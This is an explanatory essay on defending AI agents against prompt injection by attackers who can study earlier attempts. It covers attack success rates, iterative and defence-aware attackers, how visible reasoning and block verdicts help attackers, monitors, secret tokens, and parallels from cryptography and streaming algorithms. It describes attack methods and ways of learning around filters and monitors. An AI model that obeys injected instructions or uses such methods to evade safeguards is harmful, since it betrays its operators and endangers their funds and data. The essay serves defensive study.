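# Keeping AI agents secure when attackers can study every past attempt

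## What attackers can learn from earlier attempts

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to take actions, such as sending email or moving money. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can write text that makes the agent follow their instructions instead of those of the person or company it works for. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Attackers may put the text in a web page or a shared document, or send it to the agent directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives the example of an email that an agent has to summarise, which contains a hidden instruction to send out recent internal messages. One such text on a public page can compromise every agent that reads the page.

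Suppose a small charity has an agent that answers its email and pays small invoices. For transparency, the charity posts every incoming message and every reply on a public page. A stranger writes in, posing as a supplier with new bank details. The agent declines and explains that it changes bank details only after a phone call. The next stranger reads that reply and tries something else. The fortieth stranger can read thirty-nine failed attempts, each with an explanation of why it failed. The strangers don't need to know each other or be skilled, and the fortieth may send only one message.

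The charity's page is an attempt record, meaning the stored history of attacks on a system and any of the system's responses it includes. Some real attempt records are fully public. In Freysa, a 2024 game, players tried to persuade an AI agent to hand over its prize money, and they could all see each other's attempts.

### Jailbreaks, and how to count successes

Jailbreaks and prompt injections use overlapping tricks, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something its developer has told it to refuse. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this difference matters to a defender. A model facing a jailbreak only has to refuse, while an agent facing an injection has to ignore the planted text and still finish its job using the genuine material around it. If the charity's agent stops work whenever a message looks odd, it protects the money but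 leaves real suppliers unpaid. Refusing a legitimate request is called a false block, and any defence can look excellent if its false blocks aren't counted.

The attack success rate, the usual measure of attacks, can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios or goals for which at least one attempt succeeds. The two can differ enormously. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios and gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each. With the model's extended reasoning on and the extra safeguards off, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (33%). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which covers a large public competition, uses the first version and divides successes by all chats. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the second,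 also common, in which a goal counts as reached if any one of a fixed number of responses passes.

The method of judging success also matters. Nguyen and colleagues scored jailbreaks written in less common languages in two ways. Checking for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while using a language model to grade the usefulness of the answers gave 2.7%. Many of the responses that passed the first check only translated the request back into English. Attacks on agents are often easier to score, because the test is whether a specific action happened, such as a payment going out.

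### Three separate advantages

The fortieth stranger is better placed than the first, and it is easy to misdescribe why. Three advantages tend to get mixed up.

Attackers can succeed by repeating a request, even if they learn nothing from the failures. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same request can fail many times and then work. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times each in their plain wording. None of those plain requests had worked on Llama 2 in the main benchmark, but when the grading model could pick the best of 100 replies, it marked half of the requests as successes. Half is probably an overestimate, because some replies were incoherent and the grading model had 100 chances per request to make a mistake.

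Attackers also benefit from knowing how a defence works. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of a layered defence for systems that answer questions from a document store, reports an attack that succeeded by reusing misleading text from earlier work and omitting one string. The attacker ran no search and never queried the model. The paper describes such a defence as "beaten by someone who read the specification".

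Attackers can also learn from the record of what people tried and how the system responded. This record can matter a great deal even when the number of tries stays fixed. In a control experiment in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), attackers who could see their own history won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who could not see it won none.

These advantages reinforce each other. A long enough record reveals much of the design, and someone who knows the design can build a copy and attack it to create a private record. Anthropic argues that real attackers are usually worse off than the attackers in its tests, partly because they do not know the target deployment and partly because repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. A public log lets an attacker learn from attempts for which other people risked detection, as the fortieth person at the charity did from the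 previous thirty-nine.

### Why "adaptive" means two things

Research papers often describe attackers as "adaptive", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. According to He and colleagues, the confusion arises because machine-learning researchers use the word for attackers who know the defence, while security researchers use it for attackers who refine their attempts by interacting with the target.

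The machine-learning sense of "adaptive" has a history in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. Defences could look strong against attacks that took no account of them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) calls such attackers "oblivious" and gives them little attention because "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard". It also treats it as a warning sign when a supposedly adaptive attack does no better than an oblivious one, because the attack was most likely badly designed. An attacker can be adaptive in this sense with a single attempt, as in the case of the omitted string. The security sense also covers an attacker who knows nothing about the mechanism and just keeps changing the text.

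Several researchers have tried to make the terminology more precise. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) proposed "adapted" for attacks based on full knowledge of the defence. He and colleagues prefer "defense-adaptive" and "iterative-adaptive". Usage was still inconsistent in July 2026, when *TriShieldRAG* had to specify which sense it was using.

A defence-aware attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack against it. An iterative attacker changes each attempt based on earlier responses. One person can be both, and He and colleagues assume an attacker who is both. A static attack is one that its author wrote in advance and does not change for the system under test. Transfer is when an attack found on one system also works on another.

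### What a record can show

The charity's page shows nearly everything. Most records show less, and each further detail is worth something different to an attacker. From least to most, a record may show:

1. That someone tried. A bare count gives away little. It shows that other people think the target worth the trouble, and a prize still unclaimed after 500 attempts suggests that the obvious ideas have failed.

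2. The text of the attempt. Now an attacker can see which ideas those were and skip them. Without outcomes the texts are a pile of drafts of unknown quality, though a sender who submitted ten variants of one message may have been getting somewhere.

3. Whether the defence blocked it. This is a single yes or no, but it turns the pile into labelled examples. Two nearly identical messages with different verdicts show roughly where the line runs. Some automated attackers need nothing richer: Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that attackers trained by trial and error can work from success or failure alone. (Getting past a filter is not yet success, since the model may still ignore the message.)

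4. Which component blocked it. Some Anthropic products have one safeguard that inspects material coming in and another that checks the agent's actions going out, and an attack has to defeat both. Suppose one wording in a hundred gets past each. An attacker who learns only "blocked" needs about 10,000 tries on average to pass both at once. An attacker who knows which safeguard objected can find something that passes the incoming check in about 100 tries, keep it, and spend another 100 or so on the outgoing one. The sum assumes that the attacker can adjust for one check without upsetting the other, which won't always hold.

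5. The full reply. A refusal often includes its reason, and a partial success shows how near the attempt came. Kurakin and colleagues scored attempts this way: 0.4 for getting the agent to use the intended tool, with more for each correct detail, up to 1. An attacker with that kind of score can improve on a failure instead of starting again.

6. The model's reasoning, meaning the working text it produces before it answers. This can reveal what made the model suspicious. Kurakin and colleagues compared hidden with visible reasoning, with 150 tries per scenario. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, visible reasoning raised the share of scenarios broken from 27% to 39%, and against the stronger Gemini 4 Argon from none to 8%. Two older models moved by two points, which on 100 scenarios is two scenarios and could easily be chance.

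Some tests give the attacker more information than any public log is likely to contain. In *PIPES* (2026), the attacker sees the agent's reasoning, reply and proposed tool calls after every failed attempt, along with the defence's reasoning and verdicts. This access is deliberately generous, but the attacker gets at most ten attempts.

Even if a defender publishes nothing, attackers can pool records of their own attempts. Kurakin and colleagues built a small software version of this, an attacker made up of eight teams of two agents, with shared rankings of the best attempts so far and a board for notes.

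Defenders can also read the record of past attacks, and they usually have a fuller copy than outsiders do. Model developers commonly collect attacks that worked in internal tests and train the agent to resist them, though the number of attacks is a poor guide to their value for training. When He and colleagues compared two methods of finding attacks, the method that succeeded more often produced the less robust agent after training, partly, they concluded, because it repeated much the same trick in different words. A public log in which attackers copy one another could have the same weakness as training material.

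The defender can also use the record during an attack. A stateful monitor judges each request together with earlier ones, so it can detect that message forty is a small edit of message thirty-nine. Jain and colleagues found that a defender with memory of earlier rounds was defeated less often than one that judged each message alone. Many defences keep no such memory, so only the attacker can draw on earlier messages.

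### Tries without any learning

To tell whether a record helped, one has to know what plain persistence would have achieved. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and reaches even odds after 35. A defence that cuts the success rate per attempt to 0.2% lowers the chance over 100 tries to 18%, but over 1,000 tries it rises back to about 87%. A 2% success rate per attempt, which is a good result against an attacker who gets one try, is therefore a poor result against a large group of attackers.

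The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one failure carries no information about the next try. Actual success can be lower than the formula predicts, most simply because the tries may not be independent. If an attacker repeatedly sends the same text to a system that has no randomness, every reply will be the same, and *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting distinct responses to catch this. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports a milder version of the problem. Its best type of attack worked about half the time on a small open model. From those measurements, the paper estimates 99.6% success within ten tries, but 93.6% for an attacker who only resends one prompt. The estimates rest on 24 samples, and their ranges overlap.

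Differences between targets make the formula even less accurate. Take two agents, one that gives way 4% of the time and one that never does. Their average rate is 2%, for which the formula gives an 87% chance of success within 100 tries. But the weak agent almost certainly gives way by then and the other never will, so the true average is about 49%. Each failed try is evidence that the attacker is facing the agent that never gives way. When targets differ, the true average is always below the formula's result, provided each target keeps its own fixed p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in jailbreak data on 159 requests. For each single request, the gap to certain success shrank exponentially with more tries. On most models, the gap for the average over all requests shrank much more slowly, because a few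 requests had tiny chances of success.

In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 on computer use, for example, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of attempts succeeded (with extended reasoning, without extra safeguards). The formula would put the chance of breaking a scenario at 66%, or about nine of the 14, but all of the successes, about 15 of them, came from a single scenario. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5's successor, the newer model did similarly or better on every prompt injection test reported.

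Learning, by contrast, increases p as the attacker finds out what works. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each. The attacker started with a ready-made injection and could revise it in response to the agent. Against GPT-5.5, the first attempt worked on 0.49% of tasks. The formula predicts 27% after 64 attempts, but the attacker succeeded on 65%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the first attempt worked on 2.05% of tasks. The formula predicts 73%, but the attacker succeeded on 31%.

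Within one experiment, the formula's predictions were both far too high and far too low. GPT-5.5 looked about four times as safe as the other model on the first attempt but ended up about twice as vulnerable. It's harder to say how much of this came from reading the agent's responses. The revised attacks may have been better written than the ready-made one, which might also have helped an attacker who never saw a response.

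## The case for and against keeping defences secret

If attackers improve by learning, a defender can try to give them less to learn from. The charity could take down its page, stop explaining its refusals and tell nobody how its checks work. Many programmers would object to relying on that last measure, quoting the slogan "no security through obscurity". The slogan shortens an 1883 argument that allowed for one kind of secret.

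### Keys and mechanisms

In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that many French officers could use over a long period. One was that the system must not need secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, codebooks or machines, and he explicitly excluded the key. Another requirement was that correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked. He worried that, even without traitors, the enemy might capture the equipment in any engagement if enough officers carried it. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

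A door lock shows the difference between a key and a mechanism. The mechanism is the arrangement of pins and springs, which is the same in every lock of that model, so a burglar can buy one and take it apart. The key is the pattern of cuts that fits one door. A burglar who understands the mechanism still has to find the cuts, and a householder who loses the key can have the cuts changed without replacing the door. If the lock were safe only while nobody understood the pins, anyone who took one apart could put every house with that model at risk.

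How easily the owner can replace a secret matters more than whether it is called a key. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a 2003 discovery that anyone with an ordinary key to one door of a building could work out the master key. The discoverer knew of no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, since replacing a master key means refitting every door. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, note that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget his requirement that keys be replaceable.

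The mathematician Claude Shannon took up the same idea in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where he assumed that the enemy knows the system and lacks only the key. He answered the complaint that this is unrealistic by arguing that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because "one must expect his system to be found out eventually". He also pointed out that if the enemy doesn't know which of several ciphers is in use, the choice of cipher can count as part of the key.

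One way to measure the value of hiding a mechanism is to count the possibilities it adds for an attacker. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. Leaving the attacker unsure whether a message uses this cipher or one of two others with a similar number of keys triples the possibilities. Adding one random letter to a key multiplies them by 26. Hiding the mechanism adds some security, but usually not much, because a defender has only a few plausible mechanisms to choose from.

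A huge number of possible keys doesn't guarantee safety either. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of English are enough to leave only one likely solution to the letter-swapping cipher, because the cipher preserves the patterns of the language. Any secret becomes easier to work out if each use reveals a little of it.

### Traps that work once

Soldiers have good reasons to hide their defences, but programmers often disagree with them about secrecy. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) tries to explain why, starting with the example of a pit covered by leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it will rarely catch the same person twice, and it will catch nobody once a survivor has told the others. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers come only once, learn nothing from the attempt and can't pass on what they know.

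Attackers on computers can usually try again with little effort. Swire gives the example of a program with twelve possible ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. An attacker with a single copy has an 11 in 12 chance of ruining it, but one with plenty of copies can try each way in turn and will find the one that works after six or seven tries on average. The charity's agent is even more exposed than the program, because every failed attempt leaves a public explanation.

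Swire's 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The case for openness assumes that disclosure helps attackers little, that outsiders improve the design and that fixes reach other users. Swire thought that at least one of these assumptions often fails. The charity has no security staff and would probably gain little from publishing its agent's settings. A company whose model runs thousands of agents could gain a great deal from outside scrutiny, but disclosure could also help its attackers a great deal. The company is therefore nearer to the "information sharing" corner, where it makes sense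 to tell vetted testers more than the public.

To place a case in the table, a defender has to judge how much attackers learn from each attempt. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that this is harder than Swire allowed, and that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that it is often hard. He and Shostack could only guess how much attackers learn, but experiments can measure it by comparing attackers who have a record of past attempts with attackers who don't.

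Swire had argued that attackers can't always rerun a program at will, for instance when it runs on someone else's computer. Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected in *Re* (2004), a reply on a security mailing list. He wrote that researchers normally have full control of the program they are studying. They can run it without limit and undo anything that goes wrong, so they may use only the final, successful attack on the real target. Aitel counted web applications among the few exceptions.

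The arguments for and against secrecy each hold for part of today's AI. When a company runs a model on its own servers, outsiders have to send their attempts to the company, which can count them and look for connections. If it releases the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) instead, anyone can download the model and practise in private. A charity that builds its agent on such a model can hide its instructions and filters, but attackers can still study how the model itself responds by running their own copy.

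Swire made an exception for surveillance. A hidden camera can film a hundred trespassers without any of them noticing, whereas a pit is exposed when it catches someone. A filter is exposed in the same way when it blocks a message. A monitor that alerts staff without changing the agent's reply is more like the camera, so it can stay secret through many attempts.

Defenders can reveal secret monitoring by acting on what they learn from it. Swire describes how the Allies faced this dilemma after breaking the German Enigma cipher, because diverting every threatened convoy would have revealed that they were reading the messages. In July 2026, the security training company PentesterLab (2026) asked whether open-source software was starting to face a similar problem, as AI helped maintainers write and deploy fixes much faster. A public fix shows attackers where the flaw was, just as an agent that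 suddenly stops paying a particular account reveals that the defender has become suspicious of it.

### When openness helps both sides equally

Secrecy also makes life harder for people who want to find flaws and report them. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, showed that under ideal conditions this cost exactly cancels the benefit. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, builds on a statistical model of software testing. Testers tend to find the easy flaws first, so the flaws that remain get harder and harder to find. After t hours of testing and fixing, the rate at which further testing turns up failures is about

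K / t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If the testers had the code and the attackers don't, attackers find flaws at the lower rate K / (λt). That is the advantage a defender hopes for. But if the testers had to work without the code too, their t hours were worth only t / λ hours of open testing. The attackers' rate is then

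K / (λ × t/λ) = K / t

and the λ has disappeared. With λ = 5, a flaw that would have taken ten minutes to find takes fifty. Attackers need longer for each flaw, but the testers have left more flaws for them to find.

The result assumes that there are many independent flaws, that people find them at random and that someone fixes each one immediately. Anderson didn't claim that real systems meet these conditions. He wanted to draw attention to the departures from them that decide whether openness or secrecy is better in a particular case. AI defences depart from them in several ways.

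An AI developer can give its own testers the full design, the filter's scores and the model's reasoning, while outsiders see only replies. Secrecy then slows the attackers without slowing the testers, which is probably the best argument for secrecy that Anderson's model allows. But insiders may do only a small part of the useful testing. Anderson considered a commercial product with dozens of inside testers and perhaps tens of thousands outside. Even with λ as high as 100, the outsiders' work soon outweighs the insiders'. He also thought that evaluators paid by the vendor were often much worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders.

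The flaws in a language model are unlikely to be independent, since one trick can work in many different wordings. A defender who relies on hiding a family of related flaws may therefore lose all the protection at once. Anderson gives the example of the processors that protect cash-machine PINs, which had been around for about 20 years with little attention from outside the payment industry. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Related flaws can also help the defender, because one improvement may remove a whole family of them, as programmers were trying to do with a common type of memory error.

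Developers also can't always fix a flaw when they learn of it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often fix ordinary software within weeks, that the fix fully removes the flaw, and that automatic updates can deliver it. They concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI research than in software. They were writing about research that people might misuse, such as text generators that could produce fake news, so their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to safeguards. But one of their reasons, that people can use knowledge of how a detector works to avoid it, does apply. Training a model to resist a known attack may also leave the underlying weakness in place, so a reworded attack still works. But a company that hosts its own model can change it for every customer at once, whereas Anderson observed that most network attacks of his day used flaws for which many users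 had not installed the existing fix.

Anderson's last example shows a limit on what either policy can do. In it, a system has a million flaws, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find it. An attacker needs only one flaw, and finding one takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours finds only about 1,000 flaws, so the chance of having fixed the one the attacker finds is about 0.1%. If secrecy slowed the attacker fivefold and the defender not at all, the attacker would need 5,000 hours. The extra time would be useful, but nearly all of the flaws would remain.

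### Attackers who don't think of everything

Another argument for obscurity is that human attackers overlook things. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, pointed out that modern cryptography assumes attackers have limited computing power but treats them as perfect programmers, who will find any workable attack that exists. If inventing an attack is hard, a design that is difficult to understand might give protection, just as a calculation that takes too long does. Pavlovic called this "one-way programming" and presented it as something researchers might achieve.

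Swire had noticed the same limits in practice. Some attackers follow someone else's instructions, and if a step fails, they don't know why. Security experts also told him that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Both observations apply less now that an unskilled attacker can give a language model the record of past attempts and ask for a better attack. The agent teams that Kurakin and colleagues built shared their notes automatically.

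Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models attackers who vary their attempts or learn from successes and failures. He finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential growth on the attacking side. The reason is easiest to see with independent layers, where each extra layer multiplies the number of tries a blind attacker needs.

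Layered defences multiply the work an attacker must do, but most of that benefit disappears once attackers learn which layer blocked them. A defender could therefore publish the number of layers, and even how they work, and still gain a lot by answering every blocked message with the same short refusal. However, an honest supplier whose invoice is blocked would get no explanation either.

Pavlovic also proposed that defenders study their attackers. An attacker outside a wall needs to find only one unguarded way in, but once inside has to hide every sign of being an attacker, because the defender needs to spot only one. A stateful monitor can use this advantage, since a message with flawless wording may still come from a day-old account or closely resemble the previous day's failed attempts. Such signs should be kept secret because an attacker who knows them can remove them. But honest senders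 can also have day-old accounts, so a monitor that relies on a single sign will block some legitimate messages.

### Which parts of an AI defence work like a key

Many agents put markers around text from outside so that the model can tell a stranger's email from its operator's instructions. If the markers never change, an attacker can imitate them. Some systems therefore build a new random string, or token, into the markers for each session. An attacker who writes an email beforehand can't know the token, and tokens from earlier sessions are useless. With 128 random bits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible tokens, too many to guess. The operator can publish the whole scheme without weakening it, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

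A secret token that marks where untrusted text begins and ends is only partly like a key. It stops an attacker from forging the boundary, but the model may still follow an instruction inside it. An attacker talking directly to the agent might also get it to repeat the token, then use the token in the same session. Both problems arise because the model itself has to handle the token and keep to the boundary. A token works much more like a key when ordinary software outside the model checks it.

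A trained model's habits of suspicion have almost none of the advantages of a cryptographic key. Every customer who uses the model gets the same habits. Changing them takes new training and new tests, and may make the model worse at its job. Every reply also reveals a little about how they work. A classifier, a separate model that scores messages as safe or dangerous, has the same problems. Retraining it costs less than retraining the main model, but each verdict still reveals something about where it separates safe messages from dangerous ones.

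The system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions to the model, is harder to replace than it may look. An operator can reword it in minutes, but the rules matter more than the wording, and the operator usually has to keep them because the business depends on them. For example, the charity's agent changes bank details only after a phone call. Rewording that instruction doesn't produce a new secret, and the agent reveals the rule whenever it applies it.

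The charity's rule doesn't need to be secret, because a stranger who knows it still can't answer the real supplier's phone, as long as the charity calls the number it already has. A rule that told the agent to distrust urgent-sounding messages would need to be secret, because anyone who read it could write a calmer message. Asking what a stranger could do after reading a rule is an easy way to find out whether the rule depends on secrecy.

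Swire suggested making other defences more like keys by moving the pits. If the defender digs new pits at random every night, attackers can't use what they learned from earlier attempts. He proposed shipping software in many slightly different versions for the same reason. An operator could likewise vary an agent's filters from one session to the next. Swire warned that digging new pits takes work, that each new arrangement must be at least as safe as the old one and that variations may cause new faults. For agents, the variations must also differ in which attacks they miss. If one attack passes all of them, the attacker doesn't need to know which is in use.

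### Whether a delay is worth having

Even a secret that is certain to leak may last long enough for the defender to improve the system. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries made a similar argument about ciphers. They said that wartime orders mattered for only three or four hours, so a cipher that took that long to break was good enough, especially if officers could change the key at will. Kerckhoffs disagreed for three reasons. Some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Once the enemy has worked out a key, they can immediately read every later message that uses it. And although a system must let its users change keys, nobody should count on them managing to do so throughout a long campaign.

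All three points have counterparts for agents. Patching an agent doesn't bring back money it has already sent to an attacker. An attack that works on one agent may work immediately on every other agent with the same defence. Updates are also often late. Anderson cites a study in which IBM fixed faults in its mainframe software the eighth time someone reported them.

The value of secrecy depends on how long it delays attackers compared with the time between updates. Suppose attackers need ten days to find a working attack on a secret defence and two days if they can read the design. If the developer replaces the defence every 30 days, attackers have a working attack for 20 days out of 30 with secrecy and 28 without, so secrecy helps only a little. If the developer replaces it every seven days, secrecy reduces the time attackers have a working attack from five days out of seven to none.

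This simple model assumes that each update forces attackers to start over. If most old attacks also work on the new version, the developer gains the ten days only once. The defender also needs to know roughly how fast attackers learn, which Shostack thought people would underestimate. So a delay most helps a company that hosts its own model, updates it often and tests whether old attacks still work, and does little for a charity that sets up an agent and leaves it alone for a year.

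Delaying disclosure of a flaw can also let vendors put off fixing it. Swire accepted that it may be right to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. Anderson agreed that vendors need some notice, but described one that spent the whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame. He reported growing support for publishing flaws after a fixed period, because without that threat "little may get done".

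### What AI developers and researchers disclose

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 outlines some safeguards and reports the results of attacks on them. However, its reassurance about real attackers depends partly on those attackers not knowing the target deployment.

One objection is that deployments don't stay secret, and the attack in *TriShieldRAG* shows how much damage a leaked specification can do. In Anthropic's favour, deployments differ, so learning which tools and payment rules one charity uses tells an attacker little about the next. In that respect these details are like a cryptographic key. Unlike a key, though, they are hard to change after they leak, and the charity's public page would soon reveal them.

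Researchers who test defences tend to follow Shannon. For example, the *PIPES* experiments give the attacker inside knowledge of the defence, as do He and colleagues. Results from such tests remain meaningful if the design leaks. A developer could fairly object that they exaggerate the danger to a product whose design is still secret. Testers can address this by running the test with and without inside knowledge, allowing the same number of attempts each time, and publishing both success rates. The difference shows how much of the protection would be lost if the design leaked.

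Developers may also have commercial reasons for keeping defences secret. Swire argued in his 2001 draft that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies have strong incentives to do the same. In a later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, he separates the wish to stop attackers from the wish to beat competitors. An AI company that withholds the details of a classifier may have both motives, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart. If the company is worried about attackers, it can still show the details to independent testers under a confidentiality agreement and let them publish how well the classifier holds up against someone who knows those details.

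## Proofs about how answers give away a hidden secret

A defender can give away a secret just by answering questions, because every answer that depends on the secret reveals a little of it. Computer scientists have proved how quickly this can happen for streaming algorithms, which summarise data too large to store, such as internet traffic. Most of these algorithms save memory by relying on hidden random choices.

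*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem as a game. In each round, an attacker chooses the next piece of data after seeing all the earlier data and answers. The algorithm then updates its summary and publishes a new answer. The attacker wins if any answer is badly wrong. The game has one attacker, but forty strangers who read the charity's public page and build on each other's attempts are in much the same position as one attacker with forty turns.

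The usual guarantee for these algorithms says the answer will probably be close to the truth for any data fixed in advance. The proof requires the data to be independent of the algorithm's random choices. If an attacker picks data in response to the answers, the data depend on those random choices and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Three questions that reveal everything

Suppose a bank wants to notice when money piles up in a few accounts. One useful measure is the sum of the squared balances. If 100 accounts hold £1 each, the sum is 100, but if one account holds all £100, it is 10,000. A bank with too many accounts to track separately can estimate the sum with a method by Alon, Matias and Szegedy, which Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, use as their opening example. The bank secretly gives each account a random sign, +1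 or −1, and keeps a single running total. A deposit of £1 into account i adds that account's sign sᵢ to the total, and a withdrawal subtracts it. If x is the list of balances and s is the list of signs, the total is s·x, and the estimate is its square:

(s·x)² = (sum of all xᵢ²) + (sum of sᵢsⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of different accounts)

The first part is the right answer. In the second part, each product sᵢsⱼ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the errors average to zero, provided the signs are independent of the balances.

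Suppose four accounts have the hidden signs (+1, −1, −1, +1). An attacker who sees the estimates puts £1 in account 1 and £1 in one other account, then repeats this with each remaining account. The estimate is 4 if the two signs match and 0 if they differ.

| Balances | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 16 | 4 |
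| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |

After three questions, the attacker knows that accounts 2 and 3 have the opposite sign to account 1 and that account 4 has the same sign. The attacker still doesn't know whether account 1 is plus or minus, but doesn't need to, because reversing every sign leaves every estimate unchanged. If the balances match the signs (1, −1, −1 and 1), all the errors add up and the estimate is 16 instead of 4. If every balance is 1, the signed total cancels and the estimate is 0. With £1,000 in every account, the estimate would still be 0, although the true value would be 4,000,000.

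In practice, the bank would average the estimates from many independent lists of signs, about 1/ε² of them for a relative error of ε. Averaging slows an attack, but Woodruff and Zhou describe one that still works. The attacker adds £1 to each account in turn and leaves it there only if the estimate rises by more than it should. With n accounts, the true value never exceeds n, but for a fixed number of lists the estimate grows at least as fast as n^1.5.

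Ben-Eliezer and colleagues showed that the attacker can also push the estimate below half the true value using deposits alone. After a large first deposit, the attacker pays £1 into a new account, then another £1 if that account's signs tend to lower the estimate. The number of deposits needed grows only in proportion to the number of lists.

Even yes-or-no answers can give an attacker enough information to make a random sample unrepresentative. Suppose an auditor keeps a random sample of payments to estimate the typical amount, and an attacker can see which payments the auditor keeps. The attacker starts with a payment of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the auditor keeps a payment, the attacker's next one is halfway between it and the top of the remaining range. Otherwise, the next one is halfway between it and the bottom. Every new payment is then larger than all those in the sample and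 smaller than all the others. The sample ends up containing exactly the smallest payments, although the auditor chose at random.

### Replacing the secret before it leaks

An algorithm that makes no random choices has no secret to leak, but for many of these problems it would need about as much memory as it takes to store all the data. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues instead proposed running several independent copies of a randomised algorithm and using them one after another, a method they call sketch switching.

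The bank would run many copies, each with its own hidden signs, and feed every deposit to all of them. It publishes an estimate from the first copy and changes that number only when the copy's current estimate has moved by more than a set percentage. Until then, the attacker learns only that the number hasn't changed. Anyone who knew the attacker's strategy could have predicted the deposits made during that time, so they don't depend on the copy's hidden signs. Publishing a new number reveals something about those signs, so the bank then stops using that copy and switches to the next, which has processed all the same deposits but has never influenced a published answer.

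The bank needs about as many copies as there are changes in the published number. If the true value can only grow, it can go from 1 to 1,000,000 in about 145 steps of 10%, however many million deposits arrive along the way. (The formal theorem uses finer steps, so it needs more copies.)

Answers that rarely change can also protect a single copy. Suppose a system gives 100 yes-or-no answers and changes its answer at most twice. Only 9,902 sequences of answers are possible, compared with about 10³⁰ if every answer can vary freely. An attacker with a fixed strategy can therefore produce at most 9,902 different series of inputs. If the copy has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of failing on any particular series, the attacker's overall chance of success is at most about one in 1,000. In streaming algorithms, making failure this unlikely often takes only moderate extra memory.

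Another solution is to add noise. Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics so that no one person's data has much effect on the result. Woodruff and Zhou explain how researchers have used it to protect an algorithm's random choices instead of people. The algorithm runs many copies and publishes a slightly noisy median of their answers, so each answer reveals very little about any one copy. The leaks from separate answers partly cancel out, so protecting 10,000 answers takes roughly 100 copies, times some logarithmic factors, instead of 10,000.

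For some problems, the extra memory needed can't fall much below this square root. *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem that an ordinary algorithm can solve with memory proportional to (log w)², while any algorithm that withstands an adaptive attacker needs at least w. For other problems, such as when the bank's customers can only deposit money, specialised methods protect the estimate with almost no extra memory.

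Kaplan and colleagues' proof uses a connection to statistics. An analyst who surveys a random sample and keeps choosing new questions based on earlier answers can end up describing quirks of the sample instead of the population. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the sample sizes that different methods need to answer k such questions with error at most α. The table shows the results for 10,000 questions and an error of one percentage point, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

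| Method | Formula | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| All questions fixed in advance | 1/α² | 10,000 |
| New sample for every question | k/α² | 100,000,000 |
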